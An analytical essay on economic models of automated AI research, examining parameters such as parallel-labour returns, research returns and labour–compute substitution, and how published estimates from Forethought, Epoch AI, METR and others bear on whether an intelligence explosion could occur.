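The expected best of N normally distributed attempts grows more slowly than any power of N. It is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. If a workforce's output depends only on its best attempt, no fixed exponent λ above zero can describe that output as N keeps growing.

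Agents that share their findings do better, up to a point. A team of ten that shared a forum outscored the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge on a single solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The result for large teams is tentative because each size had only one to five runs. Some of the decline could also come from a poor forum, since its index listed only the newest and unread posts in the largest teams.

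Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in very small groups in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 working separately, and five solved as many as 33. The solve rate rose from 4.6% with three agents to 8.0% with five, slightly faster than the number of agents. However, the five-agent teams' successes all came from four of the 25 games. Separate agents did better when the budget was small, and communication brought no advantage on a benchmark where agents could not reliably tell which of their partial solutions was better, a problem that much real research shares.

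Researchers at Meta came closer to measuring a returns curve in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They entered one, two, four or eight agents in past machine learning competitions and recorded where they would have ranked. Eight agents that built on each other's solutions reached the 59.9th percentile after three hours, slightly above the 56.8th that one agent reached after 24. Both used 24 agent-hours, and the difference is within the margin of error, so there was no visible loss from working in parallel. But after 24 hours, eight agents ranked only slightly higher than four, at the 71.8th percentile compared with the 71.2nd.

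The formula that fits these results uses the logarithm of the number of agents instead of a power. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also kept the parameter for the number of agents fixed and used a newer model's results with one and two agents to predict its results with eight. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points. They suspect that this parameter depends on how the agents are organised and not on which model they use. If that is right, measurements made today could help estimate λ for future models. But each agent came with its own graphics processor, so the experiment increased computing power along with labour. A λ for labour alone would be lower. *ENPIRE* (2026) has the same problem. It reports much faster progress in robotics research with more agents, but each agent had its own robot.

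Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, kept total spending equal instead. Four separate agents, each with a quarter of the budget, beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 10% to 21% on average. They brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, which is the closest of the four to the research that the forecasting models are about.

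These comparisons don't show that λ for AI is near 1, because the lone agent is a weak baseline. Today's agents get stuck. In the contest-programming runs, Tan and colleagues saw a single agent's edits shrink from around 100 lines to a few as its history grew. Wang and colleagues found that doubling a session from six hours to 12 raised an agent's average score on one task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Four agents can easily beat one that has stopped making progress. Trammell says a good experiment must separate the diminishing returns to parallel effort from the growing difficulty of sustained progress, and proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Current studies do parts of this, but few use more than ten agents.

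Other studies show that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found that coordination helped less once a single agent already performed well. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as agents joined, and an older model's accuracy on logical reasoning was substantially lower with eight agents than with one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but the efficiency of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

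Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested Brooks's argument on software teams of 1 to 32 agents. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, because the total amount processed kept rising with every increase in team size and the measure doesn't account for software quality.

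### More copies or faster thinking

A developer with more computing power can run more AI researchers or, within limits, make each one think faster. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster does the work of 100 researchers without duplicating anything or having to coordinate, since each step can build on the last. If N researchers work at speed s, their effective effort is

s · N^λ

Suppose the chips can run 100 researchers at normal speed and λ is 0.5. Those researchers produce an effort of 10. If the same chips run 25 researchers at four times the speed, effort is 20, and a single researcher at 100 times the speed would produce 100. The lower λ is, the more a developer gains by choosing speed over numbers. In practice, running a model faster usually takes more chip time per unit of work, so the gain is smaller than in this example.

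The choice between more copies and faster ones also affects whether progress accelerates. If every gain in software efficiency goes into more copies, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β), as in the simple model. If every gain goes into speed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(1−β). With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, growth slows in the first case and speeds up in the second.

Faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner, though. If waiting for training runs takes up a fifth of a project's time, researchers who think 100 times faster complete it only 4.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up half the time, they complete it about twice as fast. Extra copies of the researchers do not shorten the wait either. As Trammell points out, more computing power allows more streams of experiments to run in parallel, but only advances such as faster-running chips shorten each stream. The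 S^(1−β) result therefore holds only while thinking is the slow part of research.

### Using a human exponent for AI

The λ of 0.5 in the AI Futures Model is based on studies of human research and on judgment. The AI Futures Model applies this value to both human and AI coders, though it acknowledges that the two should ideally have different penalties. Adding AI coders doesn't mean recruiting weaker ones, and they can coordinate more easily, which suggests a higher λ for AI. But copies of an AI think alike, which suggests a lower one. Nobody has measured the combined effect in a large AI workforce.

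Even for humans, it is doubtful that one value of λ fits groups of every size. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers is worth 100 researchers who work 3.2 times as fast, which sounds reasonable. But it is also worth a single researcher who works 32 times as fast, which is much harder to believe. The two comparisons can't be judged on the same evidence, but the intuition fits the agent experiments, where the first few additions brought large gains and later ones brought little or nothing. If λ falls as the group grows, forecasts for millions of copies will be too optimistic when they use a value from groups of ordinary size.

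Trammell argues that the technology available at any moment limits how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He says this parameter has barely been studied.

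How much the dispute over λ matters depends on where a model uses it. The AI Futures Model applies λ only to coding labour. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.155, a hundredfold increase in coders on fixed chips multiplies experimentation by 1.9 at λ = 0.3 and by 4.5 at λ = 0.75. That gap is far smaller than the one between 4 and 32, the approximate values of 100^λ.

In models where acceleration comes from the number of AI researchers, λ can determine whether progress accelerates. Historical data gives λ/β for human researchers, so if AI researchers have a different λ, r changes in proportion. If r is 1.2 for humans (Forethought's median) and their λ is 0.5, an AI λ of 0.75 would raise r to 1.8, and an AI λ of 0.3 would lower it to 0.72, below the threshold for acceleration.

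## Fitting parameters to AI's own history

A modeller can estimate r from the history of AI research instead of taking it from fields such as semiconductors or agriculture. This requires one data series for how much the software improved, another for how much research went into it, and a method for fitting the idea production function to the two. The record is short, and the choice of series affects the estimate more than the choice of statistical method.

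### From two series to an estimate

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho 2024), written for Epoch AI, surveyed the methods and tried them on real data. The output series must be one that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. For chess programs, a gain of 100 Elo points is worth about as much as running on a computer twice as fast, so Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into savings of computing power and fitted the equation to those. Fitting it to the raw ratings would have given a different r for the same history.

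The input series is harder to choose. For chess, a modeller could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower count usually grows faster in a young field and so gives a lower r, as with the count of Intel's spending alone. Both counts leave out the growth in computing power for experiments.

With the two series in hand, the modeller integrates the idea production function between two dates:

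S(t₂)^β − S(t₁)^β = βθ · ∫ R^λ dt

Each pair of dates gives one equation. There are three unknowns, so the method needs at least four observations of S, and more to account for noise. If the data are plentiful, the modeller can use maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. If they are scarce, Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad prior over the parameters and updates it on the data. This gives an answer even with fewer observations than parameters, but the answer then depends partly on the prior.

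More data does not always help separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to the 67 annual observations that Bloom and colleagues compiled for the whole American economy. Research effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. For telling λ and β apart, the effective sample size is the number of observations multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. The fit gave a β of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a λ of 1.3 (standard error about 0.8). The ratio λ/β was far better determined, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive.

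That proviso is serious because the data could not rule out a λ of zero at the usual 5% level, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but their reasons come from outside the data. The same problem affects AI, where nearly every candidate for the input series has risen steeply for a decade and would correlate with progress whether or not it caused any.

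### Chess, computer vision and reinforcement learning

For chess, Erdil and colleagues used the record of Stockfish, an open-source program, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, so the statistical model had to allow for sudden leaps as well as small fluctuations. They estimated r at about 0.83, below the threshold of 1.

The two AI fields had much less data, and Erdil and colleagues used the Bayesian method. In computer vision, r was about 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the interval ran from 0.46 to 3.67. Doubling research effort raises efficiency by a factor of 1.4 at the lower end of that interval and nearly 13 at the upper end.

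Both intervals contain 1, so we can't tell from either field whether automated research would accelerate. The intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about the choice of series. If computer vision advanced partly because researchers had more chips each year or took ideas from other fields, the fit still attributes all of the progress to the researchers. The study's cases do not include language models, which today's forecasts are mostly about.

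### How Forethought got from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought took the computer vision estimate as its starting point, because it considered those data the best available, and adjusted it five times.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | Best data available | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | A more efficient training method also yields a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
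| Gains after training | The data leave out fine-tuning, prompting and tools | 4 |
| Fixed experiment compute | Past researchers had more compute every year | 3 |
| Fixed hardware scale | Some past gains came from methods that only work on larger systems | 1.7 |
| Approaching the limits | Returns should worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the initial one only because large upward and downward corrections happen to cancel. The first correction decides the outcome, since r would be 0.6 without it. For this correction, Forethought had to judge how many doublings of the AI workforce a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to once the models also get smarter. It chose 2, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other steps changed r by the same proportions, 1.7 would give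 a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

Forethought checked what happens if better software only makes AI cheaper to run. It estimated an r of 1 to 2 in that case and concluded that acceleration is still fairly likely. But that calculation leaves out the last three steps of the table, which together cut r from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would lower the estimate to about 0.3 to 0.6, so the case for acceleration depends heavily on AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous.

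The fourth step replaces one output series with another. Epoch AI had found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. Forethought preferred the slower rate for a world with fixed hardware, so it multiplied r by 9/16.

Forethought then set the range at a third to three times the median, 0.4 to 3.6, and treated equal proportional steps within it as equally likely. Its estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first follows from that choice, since about 58% of such a distribution lies above 1. The same proportional range around a median of 0.6 would put the chance at 27%. The 60% therefore reflects one measured number and Forethought's judgments about the adjustments.

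### The rate of software progress

Language models have no long data series to fit, so modellers assume steady growth as a shortcut and divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. The result is only as accurate as those two rates, and published estimates of software efficiency growth vary widely.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year for all stages together, and Ho (2026) estimated a factor of 10. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 at the largest scale. The table also includes the rates that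 METR and Forethought assume, and gives r for two guesses about how fast research effort has grown.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
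| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| METR, assumed for January 2026 | 5 times | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Ho, all stages | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Forethought, assumed | 16 times | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Estimates of r therefore range from 0.4 to 4 even with the same equation. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about the facts, but much of it comes from different definitions of output. Forethought's sixteenfold rate is the clearest example. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortens this to six months to include gains made after pretraining, and then halves it to three because it measures software in equivalent copies of an AI researcher. If effort doubles yearly, r is 1.4, 2 or 4 depending on which of these doubling times is used. Forethought's own estimate of r already includes the value of smarter models,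 so a modeller who used the three-month doubling time and then corrected for smarter models would count that value twice.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of these rates describe how much less compute developers need each year to repeat something an earlier model could already do. For example, the compute needed to match the pretraining performance of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5 per year.

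A forecaster, however, wants to know how fast better software pushes the best models forward, which can be harder than catching up. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, can skip the approaches that failed, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Developers at the frontier can't use these shortcuts. If the shortcuts account for much of the measured gain, rates of catch-up progress overstate r for research at the frontier. These rates can also understate r, because they miss any abilities that no older model had, and the size of both biases is unknown.

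The findings of Gundlach and colleagues cause a deeper problem. Researchers rarely observe software efficiency directly. They usually work out how much capability the growth in training compute should have produced and attribute the rest to software, assuming that

capability = S × training compute

This equation is wrong if a new method helps large models more than small ones, because the gain then depends on compute as well as the method. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of S and training compute. Better methods then help only while there is enough compute to use them. The two equations can look alike while compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing, progress under the second equation stops too, no matter how many AI researchers are at work.

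The appendix also gives a reason to doubt the gloomy reading. Researchers may have found methods suited to large systems because they expected systems to grow every year. Had compute been scarce, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small systems, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough to test them.

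### Fitting a full model

A full model has many unknowns besides r, and its builders often set several of them at once so that the model reproduces known facts. The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. AI Futures Project extrapolates the trend until the horizon reaches the length it thinks an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute at which AI could do all of a project's coding. The curve that links effective compute to the share of coding that AI does then has one free parameter left, and the modellers set it so that the curve passes through their estimate of today's coding uplift.

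The modelers used today's uplift to set the curve, so they can't also use it to test the model. Any curve with a free parameter can be made to pass through one point, even if it is wrong everywhere else.

A good fit to past time horizons may be only weak evidence for a model's assumptions. Suppose the horizon has doubled six times in two years. One modeller assumes every doubling takes four months. Another assumes the first took 4.9 months and each later one took 8% less time than the one before. Both models reproduce the six doublings in 24 months. They differ most about halfway, where the second reaches the third doubling six weeks later than the first. METR's measurements are not precise enough to detect that difference.

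Suppose both modellers now extrapolate from a horizon of 16 hours to one of about 130 working years, which takes 14 more doublings. The first modeller's curve gets there in another 56 months and the second's in about 25. A few doublings later, the second curve comes close to its limit, since all its doublings after the 16-hour horizon, however many, would fit into three years.

The AI Futures Model contains a parameter for this choice. METR found that changing it alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project argues for the accelerating version on the grounds that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point go to infinity. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a short series doesn't contain enough data to estimate either.

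Changes to the models have moved forecasts more than new data have. AI Futures Project's median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later between April and December 2025. It attributes most of this shift to better modelling, particularly of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than to new evidence. New data can also matter. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for general human-level AI, but according to AI Futures Project, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs are updated for the faster growth in compute and software since then.

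Fitting helps even less with the last stage of the AI Futures Model, where acceleration with a fixed supply of chips depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Today's coding uplift provides almost no evidence about which is faster, so two versions of the model can fit every observation to date equally well and still differ on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

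### METR's eight-parameter alternative

Thomas Kwa built METR's simpler model partly in response to these problems. It leaves out the time horizon and research taste, and describes automation with one equation for software and one for f, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = v · ln(C·S/E)

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Dividing L by 1−f accounts for the labour uplift from automation. The parameter v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute at the low end of that range and 67 times as much at the high end.

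The median forecast is 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything and that improving research taste does not speed up the growth of software efficiency. He takes the result as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold even when it is simplified considerably. Its dates seem less fragile than those of a model whose forecast can shift by 21 years when one parameter changes.

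Rival fits remain a problem. Suppose two versions of the model both put f at one third today, so that labour goes 1.5 times as fast as without AI, but one has the fastest automation in Kwa's range and the other the slowest. His starting rates for software and compute together raise effective compute 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, the fast version would reach 99% automation in about three years and the slow one in almost nine. For a year ago, the fast version implies a labour uplift of 1.09 and the slow one 1.27. Choosing between these forecasts, which are almost six years apart, would have required measuring last year's uplift to within a few percentage points.

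Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over several years, or giving older models the tasks that people now give newer ones. The second approach can recover some of the missing history, at least by showing which tasks each generation of models could take over.

Kwa doubts that a backtest of the whole model is feasible, but historical data may constrain β more than he allows, because the difficulty exponent already affected progress before AI automated much research. If the number of human researchers doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, the middle values of his exponents require a β of about 0.5, within his range of 0.3 to 1, for software efficiency to grow steadily at fivefold a year. If the inputs had grown at those rates in the past, running the equation backwards from January 2026 would put software efficiency at zero only ten months earlier with a β of 1, and 19 months earlier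 with a β of 0.7.

Much of the range therefore conflicts with fivefold growth, unless progress had only just sped up or research inputs had been growing much faster. A lower estimate of software progress would allow a higher β, since steady threefold growth requires a β of about 0.73. The conflict has a limited effect on the forecast. Kwa reports that even a β of 0.9 delays 99% automation only to 2034, because people and compute both increase quickly over the period. A model that continued past full automation with chips fixed would be much more sensitive to β.

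### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the current strength of the loop from better AI to faster AI research, rather than simulating the future. It does this by estimating the three elasticities whose product must exceed 1.

The paper uses the shortcut to estimate the return to research. For output, it takes the threefold yearly gain reported by Ho and colleagues. For effort, it combines the number of staff at leading developers, which has grown by a factor of two to three a year, with the stock of AI chips, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. These inputs should be weighted by their shares of research spending, which are private. But the two grew at similar rates, so any weighting gives roughly a tripling of effort each year. The return to research is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

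The next parameter is how much capability rises with software efficiency. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a slope of 6.5, so tripling the compute adds about seven points. The paper assumes that tripling software efficiency adds the same amount, an assumption that the findings of Gundlach and colleagues put in doubt.

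Nobody has measured the remaining quantity, the response of research effort to capability, so the paper calculates how large it must be for the product of the three quantities to reach 1. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of about 4. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which makes the product 0.56.

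The paper concludes that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The errors go both ways, and their direction matters more than the exact values. The paper considers the staff's figure very likely too high. That figure also describes people's work, while research effort includes compute. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of model development costs in an estimate the paper cites, a fourfold labour uplift raises effort by a factor of only 1.6. That is 3% per point, which lowers the product to about 0.2.

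Other choices push the product over the threshold. Replacing the threefold rate of software progress with Ho's tenfold one, and changing nothing else, raises it to 1.2. The swap is not quite fair, because the tenfold estimate is more recent and research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight points, it would be 17% a point, just above what the condition requires.

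The paper also uses a method that does not rely on staff surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one point of capability relative to running more copies. Older estimates of that relative value range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a developer would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall slightly short. No developer publishes this share. The estimates of relative value date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so this evidence is weak, but it supports the same conclusion as the main estimate.

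When METR (2026) introduced an earlier version of the paper in July, two of the authors called the choice of parameter values "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Some of their doubt is about how returns change as AI does more of the work. In one experiment described in the paper, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to the same task had estimated that each 1% gain cost them about $2,500. In a single run, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, then made almost no further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars.

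## Estimating how far compute limits research

AI companies have always added researchers and chips at the same time. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on a case that has never occurred, in which AI multiplies research labour while experiment compute stays fixed. The maximum speed-up in that case depends mainly on ρ, the exponent that sets how well labour can replace compute. Published values of ρ imply maximum speed-ups ranging from none to unlimited.

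### The ceiling on research speed

If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the largest possible speed-up from extra labour is a^(1/ρ), where a is the weight on compute and both inputs start at 1. With equal weights (a = 0.5), this ceiling is about 5.7 times for ρ = −0.4, compared with 88 times for the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155. Getting halfway to the ceiling takes 17 times as much labour with ρ = −0.4 and about 1.3 million times as much with ρ = −0.155.

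The compute weight a matters as much as ρ, though the debate is mostly about ρ. At the starting point, a is the percentage by which research speeds up if compute rises by 1%. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, a equals the share of the budget that goes to compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75 at leading AI companies, and they use 0.67.

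| ρ | σ | Ceiling if a = 1/3 | Ceiling if a = 1/2 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 16 times | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 times | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | about 1,200 times | 88 times | 14 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 59,000 times | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Replacing equal weights with Ho and Whitfill's share lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.155 from 88 to 14. Keeping equal weights and changing ρ to −0.2 reduces it by less.

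Fixed compute can prevent acceleration even if there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's staff, compute spending and software efficiency imply an r of about 0.96. In the Cobb-Douglas case (ρ = 0), labour makes up a third of the inputs and is the only part that can grow while the chips stay fixed, so r falls to a third of that value, about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill report that the same correction puts all their estimates of r below 1, including several that started above 1.

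### A value borrowed from manufacturing

The most frequently cited value comes from Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. Researchers at Epoch AI cited this figure in a blog post. They acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that labour and capital are often poor substitutes elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform expectations about AI. With a σ of 0.7, they wrote, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

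Davidson was not sure how Epoch AI arrived at "tenfold", but the growth equation gives a similar answer. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to S. Growth accelerates while λ times the percentage that 1% more labour adds to X exceeds β. With equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% at first, and less as labour becomes abundant. If λ is 1 and β is 0.3, acceleration ends after S has risen about eightfold for ρ = −0.4, and about 240-fold for ρ = −0.155. If β is instead 0.5 or more, acceleration never starts. Epoch AI's claim is therefore reasonable if the manufacturing value applies to AI research.

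Other economic estimates would do little to help the case for acceleration. Davidson had heard that they put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labour markets in developing countries, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for σ from a later version of Oberfield and Raval's work. It notes that these estimates are for traditional capital, not AI.

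Davidson gives several reasons for not applying these estimates to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the underlying data, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also describe what happens when a firm has more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

He also argues that substitution gets easier over time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them in the first year, but over decades its owners can redesign production around plentiful labour. Economists often find that Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well, and Charles Jones has suggested that this kind of redesign explains why. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. This seems plausible for how they divide tasks and choose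 experiments, but they would need compute to test any new methods that require testing.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar-looking σ of 0.61, but this σ is between different research tasks, some of which only humans can do. The resulting ceiling rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, while the ceiling from experiment compute stays fixed. Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the model leaves out experiment compute, and adding that limit could only lower the figure.

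### Evidence from four AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' own choices in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company gets its research done as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the company will use more compute per researcher, and the size of this shift depends on σ:

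ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here C is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per employee and splits its budget between compute and staff as before. If σ is 0.7, it uses only five times as much, and compute's share of the budget falls. If σ is above 1, compute's share rises.

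In this first version of the regression, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for noise in the data. That makes ρ positive, so there is no ceiling and labour can easily replace compute.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models get bigger. Instead of compute, the input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute T. The regression then has an extra term:

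ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

This time σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress unless the company could also run more large experiments. The standard error is large enough that the estimate is also consistent with the manufacturing value of 0.7.

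Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, acceleration after full automation requires only that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. They consider a negative β implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff.

### Why adjusting for model size reverses the answer

Chips became much cheaper per calculation over the decade, and companies' compute per employee rose faster than the fall in price would explain if σ were 1. In the first version, this looks like companies easily substituting compute for employees.

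However, the compute needed for a frontier model grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while frontier models need 1,000 times as much, a frontier-sized experiment costs 100 times more. In the second version, companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on an input that was getting more expensive, as one would expect if researchers can't do without large experiments.

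The second result also has a more mechanical explanation. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI's spending on the two was in that ratio in 2024. C is therefore T/3, and training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. Subtracting ln T from both sides leaves an equation about headcount alone. An estimate near zero then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive.

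The assumption also holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Later evidence suggests that the ratio may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, and a constant error in the ratio would not bias σ. But the gap is so large that there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

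The first version has problems too. Whitfill and Wu note that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate. Adding it changes the estimate completely. This is evidence against the first version but doesn't establish the second, since both could be wrong. The first version also ignores software improvements, which made experiments cheaper on top of the fall in chip prices. Accounting for them would bring its estimate closer to 1.

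### How far the company data can be trusted

Wage data are among the weakest inputs. Financial statements cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu relied on job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. The price of compute is based on chip rental rates, even though AI companies buy many of their chips.

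Causation could also run the other way. If researchers get better at using compute, they become more valuable and use more of it, so wages and compute per employee rise together without any substitution. To address this, Whitfill and Wu replaced each company's own wages with general wages for skilled workers nearby, which affect what the company has to pay but should not directly affect how its research works. The results hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13.

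Whitfill and Wu describe their other checks as qualitatively similar, and the second version's estimate of σ is close to zero or negative in all of them. The first version's estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently, with 1 inside the error range both times. A σ of 0.89 would bring back a ceiling, of around 330 times with equal weights. The data therefore don't firmly establish that σ is above 1, even in the version more favourable to acceleration.

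*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls the findings of their earlier study inconclusive. That is fair, because the earlier study shows how much the answer depends on whether experiments have to scale with the largest models, but it doesn't show whether they do.

### Do experiments have to be large?

Davidson argues that the true input is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If labour and the number of experiments both grow in proportion to S, then so does X, because the constant-elasticity function doubles whenever both inputs double. This is true for any ρ, so the condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again, however poorly the inputs substitute for each other.

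This argument fails if experiments have to stay near the frontier. Better software reduces the compute that small experiments need, but it also makes the frontier model more capable. If each experiment has to use, say, 1% of a company's compute, better software doesn't let the company run more of them on the same chips.

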